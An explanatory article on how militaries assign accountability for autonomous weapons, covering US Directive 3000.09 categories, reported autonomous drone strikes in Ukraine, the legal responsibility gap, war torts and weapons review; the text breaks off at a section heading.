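# How militaries keep autonomous weapons accountable: internal review, rules of engagement and human intervention

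## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does accountability for one require?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Older types include the automatic missile defences that dozens of militaries use because an attack can come too fast, or with too many missiles at once, for a crew to deal with each one. Newer types are drones that use image-recognition software to search an area for vehicles or people. No treaty specific to these weapons is in force, but the general law of war (the international rules on the conduct of hostilities) and each military's own rules restrain their use.

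Accountability means that people answer for what a weapon does. Nobody can question or punish a drone, so a military that wants to be accountable has to make specific people responsible for every stage of the weapon's use, from the decision to field it to the inquiry after a bad strike.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the United States, which in 2012 became the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ten years later, Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that even senior American officers misread it. The Department of Defense reissued the policy as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which supplies the definitions below. The department now also calls itself the Department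 of War, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses both names. That order, issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone who applies these definitions should check for a newer text.

### Three categories

The American policy sorts weapons by who picks the target. Academic writers more often describe a "loop" of decisions and ask where the human stands in relation to it. The two schemes roughly correspond, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains for the first two rows of the table.

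| US category | Who picks the target | What the operator can do once the weapon is active | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Sometimes nothing: the choice came earlier | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing, or nothing in time | Human out of the loop |

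Strictly, the second row is a subset of autonomous weapons. An operator who can only veto has not selected anything.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal by itself. Under the Department of Defense's definition, it may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself in the last seconds of flight. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses it in a way that makes the chosen target very probably the only one its seeker will detect. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how much such weapons can do. According to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones had software to adjust course after losing the radio signal and to detonate on their own.

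The operator may also choose a "specific target group", which means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a type of tank. A weapon sent against eight particular tanks on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same weapon is autonomous if it is sent to find any tank of that model.

In real operations, it will be less clear who selected the target. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to argue that the commander selected them, and the 2023 text does not resolve this.

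US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no fixed definition, and many states and campaigners would prefer a stricter one. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said publicly that a human in the loop was required. Allen, writing for CSIS, replied that neither the directive nor any other department policy contains such a requirement. Autonomous weapons also do not have to use artificial intelligence in the modern sense, although many people assume they do. The definitions do not mention machine learning, and some autonomous weapons long predate its current form.

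### One machine, several categories

The Israeli Harpy is the standard example of an old autonomous weapon. CSIS reports that in its autonomous mode, this drone circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source and attacks. The crew chooses the region and the class of target, but the Harpy selects the specific radar, which makes it autonomous under the American definition. If the crew instead aimed it at a radar that an operator had already selected, that flight would be semi-autonomous.

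The gap between what a machine can do and what its users let it do is wider for the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said a human still decides whether to attack when an Altius finds a possible target. Used that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon. The hardware did not change between the marketing and the interview, and a mix of system design and operating procedure put the Altius in the lower category.

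The Russian V2U is harder to classify because its users have not explained anything about it. Russia deployed it in February 2025, according to Just Security, and Ukrainian intelligence has called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target. It reportedly can perceive, select and attack targets without a radio link, but whether it has done all of this in combat is less clear. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. They later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which contradicts the first statement as written. Wreckage can show investigators what a V2U was able to do, but it may not show whether the crew gave it one chosen target or a list of target types.

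If a weapon's category depends on settings and orders, that matters a lot for accountability, because whoever controls the settings and gives the orders can change the category much faster than an engineer could redesign the weapon. The Department of Defense tries to prevent this by telling its regional commanders to use each weapon only as the department approved it, autonomous or semi-autonomous, and to seek fresh approval before using or modifying one in a way that needs senior review.

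Bondar and Mande's deeper objection is that the categories place autonomy in the wrong part of the system. Much target selection now happens in software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include that software if it can select and engage targets without an operator. This is reasonable, since the definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that only recommends targets to an officer leaves the final choice with that officer. Under the present wording, such a program can influence nearly every strike without making any weapon autonomous.

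### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported an attack in which, according to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, machines alone had chosen which soldiers to kill. He spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy.

The test reportedly took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. According to Gerald Mako's account in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones in a so-called Terminator mode cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human input in the final decision. Operators had no video feed. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled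 ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Human-piloted drones later flew over to check the results, and the tally was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Under the American definition, this is a very clear case of an autonomous weapon, because the crew chose only the area and the drones selected every target inside it.

The account is plausible but uncorroborated. The public reports trace back to Kokhanovskyy, who sells the technology. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that Ukraine does not field such systems and forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. However, Kokhanovskyy was speaking at his own government's event about something its policy prohibits, which would be a strange thing to invent. The claim may also have been useful to him, since Tom's Hardware reports that other officials there spoke of talks with defence companies about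 relaxing the rule.

The claim that the Ukrainian case was the first is weaker. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. The Ukrainian case differs because someone close to it has said the autonomy was deliberate.

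### What the law asks of the people who launch one

Authority to use a weapon comes down a chain of command, the line of officials and officers through which orders pass from political leaders to the soldier at the launcher. Each person in the chain answers to the one above. The White House memorandum defines it as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A machine can carry out an order from someone in the chain, but it can't be a member of it.

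The law of war binds everyone in the chain, and three of its duties come up constantly in arguments about autonomy. *Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or their property; it also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing means and timing with care, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

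A soldier with a rifle can make all these judgments while looking at the target. The crew near Chasiv Yar had to make them before launch, for the whole search area, and be confident that nobody protected would be there while the drones were searching for targets. On an emptied stretch of front line, that may be a reasonable assumption about civilians, but it is much less reasonable about the wounded. The Department of Defense addresses part of this problem by requiring that a weapon be designed to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input.

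The risk is even greater away from the front. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Forensic analysis showed that it was flying with no link to a human and steering itself with a commercially available chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The duty of precaution applies at exactly the moment when an attack may need to be called off, but nobody who could have done so was watching.

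### Four requirements

If a strike like that one goes wrong, a military needs four things in place to answer for it properly, and having one does not guarantee the others.

*Someone authorised the use.* The weapon itself goes through a weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon. In the United States, certain autonomous weapons also go through a senior review, in which top defence officials approve them. The particular mission is covered by the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where, against whom and on whose authority a force may use violence. Neither Small Wars Journal nor Tom's Hardware names an officer who approved the test near Chasiv Yar. Given Ukraine's stated ban, the failure was either that somebody granted an exception or that a unit went ahead without one.

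*Someone has to explain the attack.* That requires a person who made a decision and a superior or outsider with the power to demand reasons. Intervention points are moments in an operation when a named person must approve, or can stop, what the weapon does next. That person can later explain why the attack went ahead. A weapon that runs alone after launch may have only one such point, the launch. The explanation also has to be possible in practice, so the Department of Defense wants technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. In the Ukrainian case, the explanation came two years late, from a manufacturer who volunteered it.

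*Investigators can reconstruct the facts.* This depends on records and investigation, and autonomy makes both harder. Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs and no video. A drone that blows itself up on its target is likely to destroy its stored data, and without a radio link it can't transmit that data first. The Department of Defense does provide for data collection after a weapon enters service, but the stated purpose is to check that software changes have not degraded safety features. That is useful to engineers, but people investigating a particular death need to know what the sensors registered and why the software treated it as a target.

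Accountability requires consequences for failure, through discipline within the service and, for crimes, prosecution. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be prosecuted for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Directive 3000.09 sets out no procedure for punishing anyone, so these consequences have to come from general military law. The newer White House memorandum adds little. Bondar and Mande credit it with placing accountability at every level of command, but the duties in its "Accountability" section concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken strikes abroad. Prosecution is also difficult because international criminal law generally requires intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face trial, which is one form of what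 philosophers and lawyers call the responsibility gap.

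## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

A Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Nobody seems to have aimed at them, which makes the strike a good test of who answers for an autonomous weapon. The drone, a Molniya, which looks like a small aeroplane, was heading for a gas station's propane tanks but failed to clear a building on the way. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. An early official report, in prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, put the strike in the afternoon and counted nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

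Ukrainian officials and investigators say no human was steering the drone. The New York Times published their findings in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, all of which had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signal. It contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that set which kinds of object it would attack.

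All of this comes from one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. The evidence that the drone had no pilot is fairly strong, but it is less certain exactly what the software selected, because that depends on how Ukrainian experts read the code.

On their account, the operators picked one particular gas station, and the drone's software chose only which object there to hit. If the tanks at a single station count as a "specific target group", the Molniya may have been semi-autonomous under the American definition. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators selected a target category, not a victim. That's true, but they also selected the location, a gas station where civilians stop for fuel.

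### Who chose what

Neither Meduza nor The Insider names anyone who built, approved or launched the drone, so the table's entries are inferred from what such a strike requires.

| Who | What they chose | What they could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | To train the software on propane tanks and release it with a limited ability to avoid obstacles | That the drone might hit something short of the target, and whether it could notice people nearby |
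| Reviewer, if there was one | To let an experimental weapon fly over a city | That results from a test range may not hold among buildings |
| Commander | To attack a gas station, using drones that nobody could call back | That civilians would probably be there in the afternoon |
| Launching crew | To load the route and launch | The same danger to civilians, but perhaps little about how often the software failed |

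Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it had a duty to review the weapon, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Nvidia, which is further removed from the strike, confirmed that the photographed computers were its products, denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track resales. It could have foreseen that someone might misuse its chips, but could hardly have foreseen this strike.

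The commander had the most warning, because the danger to bystanders came from choosing a gas station as the target, and a commander could see that without understanding machine vision. In Sumy region, the governor counted 13 Russian attacks on gas stations in June 2026, and the Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that several injured employees or people nearby. Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region* (2026) reports that a drone killed a woman at a gas station there on 5 June and that prosecutors opened a war-crime investigation. Neither report describes the drones as autonomous.

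### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that blame of this kind runs out as weapons become more autonomous. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. There is no malfunction. The machine understands the situation and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did the same would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

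1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. For a death that an autonomous weapon causes, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible, because the more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices are theirs.
4. The officer is not responsible, because the officer did not control what the machine chose.
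5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, including anti-personnel mines.

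The fourth premise is easier to resist, since a military could declare the officer responsible. Sparrow anticipates this objection and allows that we can insist on the officer's responsibility, but only if we accept that officers will sometimes take the whole blame for things they had no control over. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's passage the classic statement of the problem.

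Sparrow's argument is about machines with something like beliefs and desires, which learn from experience and revise their own aims. He says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. The Molniya drone in the Zaporizhzhia case is much closer to those weapons. Its developers trained it to find propane tanks, somebody sent it to a place that had some, and it crashed on the way. It made no choice of its own that could shift the blame from the people who trained and sent it.

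A legal version of the gap remains, though, and it doesn't depend on the machine having a mind. A weapon may do something that looks like a war crime although none of the people involved had the state of mind that the crime requires. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, gives the sinking of a cruise ship and the downing of a passenger jet as examples.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, thought the worry rested on a false premise. Replying to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, Schmitt (2013) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a human can be responsible for an attack without controlling it at the time. Whoever programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by using a weapon that can't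 tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two are mixed. Commanders are guilty too if they ordered the attack, knew it was coming and did nothing, or found out later and took no action against those responsible.

The operator Schmitt describes looks much like the crew that launched the Molniya. But Schmitt does not say what that operator has to know, and the outcome of a trial would probably depend on that.

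The usual reference point is the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Russia has not joined it, but Ukraine has, and the court can try crimes committed on Ukrainian soil. By default, Article 30 requires a prosecutor to prove intent and knowledge. For a result such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read "would" as requiring near certainty.

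Article 30 normally excludes two kinds of fault that are common in accidents. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as when a crew launches drones despite having heard that they often crash into buildings. *Negligence* means missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed, as when the crew never asks whether the drones crash. Ordinary criminal law in many countries punishes both when someone dies. Courts other than the ICC can also be less strict about war crimes. Crootof writes that a war crime must be "willful" under international law and most national law, and that recklessness is enough for some violations.

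A prosecutor in the Zaporizhzhia case might do better to focus on the gas station, which the operators reportedly meant to hit, than on the drone's error. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to attack a civilian object intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians. If the gas station was an ordinary one and the operators knew that, a charge of intentionally attacking a civilian object could succeed regardless of how the drone selected its tank. If they honestly believed that the station supplied the army, the case would be much harder.

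Article 28, on command responsibility, sets a lower threshold. Military commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. Civilian superiors, such as the head of a drone company, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

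But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone is not a subordinate. If the crew lacked the intent that Article 30 requires, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The negligence standard therefore covers a general who should have known that a crew was using drones to murder civilians, but not one who should have known that the drones were bad at avoiding buildings.

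### Are human soldiers any easier to punish?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who has advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that this gap exists. But he argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that it proves much less than critics think, because the law leaves the same gap for human soldiers. A soldier who shoots a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, and neither has his commander. In Heller's view, accountability is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they make unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do. He expects machines to do better eventually, since they don't get tired, angry or frightened.

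Heller also addresses the "many hands" problem, the worry that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. He replies that having more contributors can make a conviction easier, since only one of them has to be guilty. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

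Heller's example is weaker than it looks, because aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a crime, and the officer in the example hasn't committed one. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which hardly describes a programmer who let a known flaw through. The Statute would allow a prosecutor to argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, but the prosecutor would again have to prove the programmer's own intent.

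Heller's case is stronger on command responsibility. In the case of Naser Orić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not identify the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. This leaves a narrow gap specific to autonomous weapons, when somebody is guilty but nobody can tell who, and their group is outside any military or civilian chain of command. Such cases may be less rare than Heller supposes. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used a commercial AI coding tool to try to build a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. If loose groups of developers start supplying front-line units directly, it may be hard to find anyone who was in charge of the developers.

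The comparison with human soldiers is only partly fair. The rest of the army doesn't repeat one soldier's mistake about a toy, but a software flaw is present in every drone that carries it, and Russia launched these drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. A soldier also has only a second or two to decide, while a crew can go months without knowing its drone's failure rate. If intent is the test, superiors can reduce everyone's risk of prosecution by telling the crew less.

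Heller's partial answer is that an operator who keeps using a weapon that has already behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance the next time. By Ukraine's account, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so by July somebody had probably seen them fail. But that helps a prosecutor only if the people who ordered and launched the strike knew about the failures.

### Making the state pay

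If no individual is guilty, the state may still be liable. Under the law of state responsibility, a country answers for what its armed forces do and owes reparations when they break the law of war. In most cases, nobody has to prove what any soldier was thinking. If Russia failed to take feasible precautions at the gas station, it owes compensation even if nobody involved wanted to hurt civilians.

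Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants to build on this. She agrees with Sparrow that some of these harms will have no culprit, but she thinks nobody *should* face criminal charges when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, and that stretching criminal law to cover such cases would damage it. In a 2015 draft of her article, Crootof observes that tort law, the branch of law under which people sue for injuries, exists for wrongs that nobody intended. Modern tort law developed in response to the accidents of the Industrial Revolution, and she suggests that autonomous weapons could lead to an international equivalent, which she calls "war torts". States would be liable for serious violations of the law of war that their weapons cause.

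The original proposal would not help victims of a lawful attack. An attack that meets the duties of precaution and proportionality can still kill civilians, and no one then owes the victims anything. Crootof calls this an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, and in *War Torts* (2022) she extends her proposal so that states would also pay for lawful but unintended harm. This would help the families in Zaporizhzhia a great deal, because they would have to prove only that a Russian weapon killed their relatives, not what the software detected or whether the gas station was a legitimate target.

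War torts do not yet exist in international law, and a state that refuses to pay under the present rules might well refuse under new ones. Payment also can't do everything a conviction does. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishing individuals deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned and helps keep blame off a whole people. Taxpayers fund the compensation, and the officer who chose the gas station may never notice it. Still, compensation gives a finance ministry a reason to ask why the army's drones keep hitting buildings, even without a criminal trial.

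### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame, rather than nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

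Elish's main cases are civilian. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, much of the blame fell on the control-room operators, though a badly designed indicator light had led them to think that an open valve was shut. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when the plane's speed sensors iced up. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, had to take over, and 228 people died. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but other people had designed the situations that made those mistakes likely.

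This could happen with weapons. The operator of a supervised system may have a few seconds to veto an attack and only the machine's display to judge it by. If the operator lets a bad attack through, the record will show that a human could have stopped it. The Molniya's crew had no veto, but they did press the button, and if Russia ever wanted someone to blame, they would be the easiest choice. Schmitt may be right that someone who deployed the weapon is always responsible, but an army can satisfy that principle by punishing a sergeant for an engineer's mistake.

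### Duties by name

Laura Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the debate has neglected what she calls "administrative accountability" (Dickinson 2018, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). This covers the inquiries, non-criminal penalties and reforms that a military can order for itself. Its main advantage is that nobody has to prove criminal intent.

A military can use this to assign responsibility before the launch, by listing the ways a weapon is likely to fail and naming a person to guard against each one. For a drone like the Molniya, a named engineer would certify how well it avoids obstacles and report every known failure. A named reviewer would decide whether it may fly over a city. The commander would have to find out who was likely to be at the gas station at that hour and sign for the answer, and the crew would confirm that the software and the route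 were the approved ones. An engineer who hid a bad test result would then have broken a duty, whatever he expected the drone to do. American military law already has such an offence, dereliction of duty, which covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect. A superior can also act on a skipped check when the drone hits its target and nobody gets hurt, whereas a war-crimes prosecutor usually can't act until after a disaster.

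In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest a simpler approach, in which a person agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does as a condition of holding a prestigious office. This guarantees that somebody will answer, but it brings back Sparrow's complaint about blaming officers for things they had no control over. It could also turn a higher-ranking person into a moral crumple zone. Specific duties avoid most of these problems, because each person answers only for a check that he or she was able to make. Schulzke gives Sparrow a similar reply in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the chain of command can solve the problem of who is responsible for what a robot does.

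Sometimes everyone will do their duty and the drone will still kill the wrong people. There will then be nobody to discipline, and the most the victims can expect is compensation. Dickinson concedes another limit, which is that these measures work only if superiors are willing to use them. If the Russian command wanted its drones to hit gas stations in Zaporizhzhia, the crew that launched this one broke no rule that their superiors cared about.

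## What must a weapon pass before it may be used?

A weapons review is the first chance to stop a weapon like the Molniya. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The duty begins when a state starts to study or develop a weapon, and it also applies when a state buys a weapon that someone else developed.

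A weapon fails review outright if a treaty bans it, if it causes needless suffering or if nobody can aim it at a particular military target. Most weapons pass, since almost any weapon that a soldier can aim has some lawful use. The circumstances of use matter more for an autonomous weapon. A drone that reliably tells a tank from a bus in an empty desert may often confuse the two in a town at dusk, so a pass means little unless the reviewer also specifies where, and against what, the military may use the weapon.

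Governments are responsible for these reviews. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, describes a long-standing arrangement in which the manufacturer builds what the state asked for and the state reviews it. The protocol creates no inspectorate to check the reviews, and states don't have to publish them. The United States never ratified the protocol but still reviews weapons. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) traces the American practice back to 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The practice rests on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

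### Software that changes after the review

Checking a weapon once works well for one that stays the same, such as a rifle that passed in 1990, but a drone's software may be a few weeks old.

A hypothetical American drone called Lantern flies to a chosen area and uses a camera to look for rocket launchers. After a few months the enemy starts hiding launchers under netting, so the developer retrains the software on new images. The retrained version finds more launchers. It may also attack farm trailers covered in tarpaulin, which the old version ignored, and nobody will know until somebody tests it.

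Wood and Hamilton think this problem is worst for large machine-learning models, because a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Militaries have good reason to retrain on current battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. In that case, reviewers who start only when the weapon is ready to deploy are always behind, and if they find a defect, the developer has to redo every version built on the defective one.

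To fix this, Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. The advisers would give input when the company wanted it, and review would run alongside development instead of coming at the end. Wood and Hamilton don't want to reduce review. They point out that many rules that look like red tape exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal, and that cutting paperwork doesn't make a model any easier to test. They say their proposal would not solve the whole problem.

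An embedded legal adviser would probably help most before a weapon enters service. The adviser could warn Lantern's designers early on that they will need evidence about farm vehicles, which is much cheaper than discovering the gap in the final month. The adviser would help less with an update that a unit needs by Friday, because testing is the slow part and a lawyer doesn't speed it up. I would also be a little worried about independence if the same adviser judged the finished weapon, because someone who has spent two years helping to shape a drone may find it hard to reject. A military could avoid that by having a different lawyer make the formal decision.

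### Which weapons need senior approval

An American autonomous weapon can face three separate checks. A legal review determines whether anyone could use it lawfully, test and evaluation establishes what it can do, and a senior review under Directive 3000.09 determines whether it satisfies the department's policy on autonomy. All three draw on much of the same evidence, but only some weapons need the senior review.

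The directive contains a flowchart with four questions, and a weapon can skip the senior review if the answer to any of them is yes. Suppose Lantern's operator normally picks each launcher on a screen, but the drone attacks launchers by itself if the enemy jams its radio.

1. *Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?* No. Lantern is new, and it has an autonomous mode, even if its crews expect to use that mode rarely.
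2. *Is it an operator-supervised defence of a crewed platform or installation against sudden or massed attacks, aimed only at objects?* No. It goes out to hunt.
3. *Is it an operator-supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also aimed only at objects?* No, for the same reason.
4. *Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against objects?* No. It explodes.

Lantern therefore needs senior approval. Fairly small changes to the design or the mission would give a different answer.

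| Imagined weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern without the jamming mode | No | An operator selects every target |
| A gun that shoots down drone swarms over a crewed base while an operator watches | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| The same gun, also set to fire at people near the fence | Yes | The exemption covers objects, not people |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
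| A device that stalls truck engines with microwaves by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

The directive does not cover some weapons, including cyber weapons, unguided munitions and mines. Excluding mines is a little odd, since a mine is about the simplest device that can kill without further input from an operator. Separate rules do restrict them, however.

The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no autonomous mode. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) is therefore too broad when it describes the review as covering semi-autonomous systems too. The exemption makes the boundary of the semi-autonomous category important, and that boundary is vague. If a scattered tank formation still counts as one "specific target group", a swarm built to hunt its members could enter service without any senior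 official approving its autonomy.

The organisation that wants a weapon does much of the initial work of deciding whether it needs review. The military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any weapon that needs approval, and acquisition rules are supposed to make them document why a weapon is exempt. They can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a weapon needs review. This group also supports the senior officials during a review, and its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. But it advises on exemptions when asked, and if a programme office wrongly decides that its weapon is exempt and doesn't ask, the directive provides no routine check to catch the mistake.

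### Two approvals

Lantern needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

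For smaller programmes, "formal development" starts only after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already matured the technology. By then, Lantern's developers could have built and flown a prototype, and the department could have spent a lot of money on it.

At this point the officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans. They must verify that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that the way it chooses targets accounts for risks to everything else in the area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For Lantern, someone should ask about farm trailers at this stage.

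Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon works:

- Tests must have assessed its performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool it.
- Its developers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
- Operators must have adequate training and a display they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off.
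- A monitoring system must be in place to notice when the environment, the data or the way people use the weapon changes.
- Lawyers must have completed the legal review.

A military might try to avoid this second approval by calling a combat mission a test. The American definition of fielding makes that difficult because it covers any operational use, including that of prototypes, and excludes only testing, exercises and experiments. Ukraine's reported Terminator flights near Chasiv Yar were meant to test the drones, but they were also an attack on enemy soldiers. On a sensible reading, an American unit would have needed approval before flying such a mission.

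### How reliable is reliable enough?

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, but it sets no pass mark. Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

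That clarification is sensible, because a drone that never fires is safe but useless. But the directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so it wouldn't settle whether Lantern passed if it attacked one farm trailer for every fifty launchers. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the department does intend there to be thresholds somewhere.

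There are decent arguments against setting a single error rate in the directive. One error in fifty might be tolerable on an evacuated plain and indefensible in a town, and developers could tune a weapon to pass a known test. But without a set rate, "acceptable" means whatever three officials accept. It would help accountability if, before anyone used the weapon, they wrote down the error rate they had accepted and for what kind of place. After a bad strike, an investigator could then tell whether the drone had performed worse than the officials expected or as they expected.

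The quality of the tests also depends on who runs them. The service that owns the weapon does much of the testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the department cut back in 2025, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and others under the office's oversight. A cheap drone might well not get this second review, but the basic testing requirements still apply to it, however the department buys it.

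### When a change means a new review

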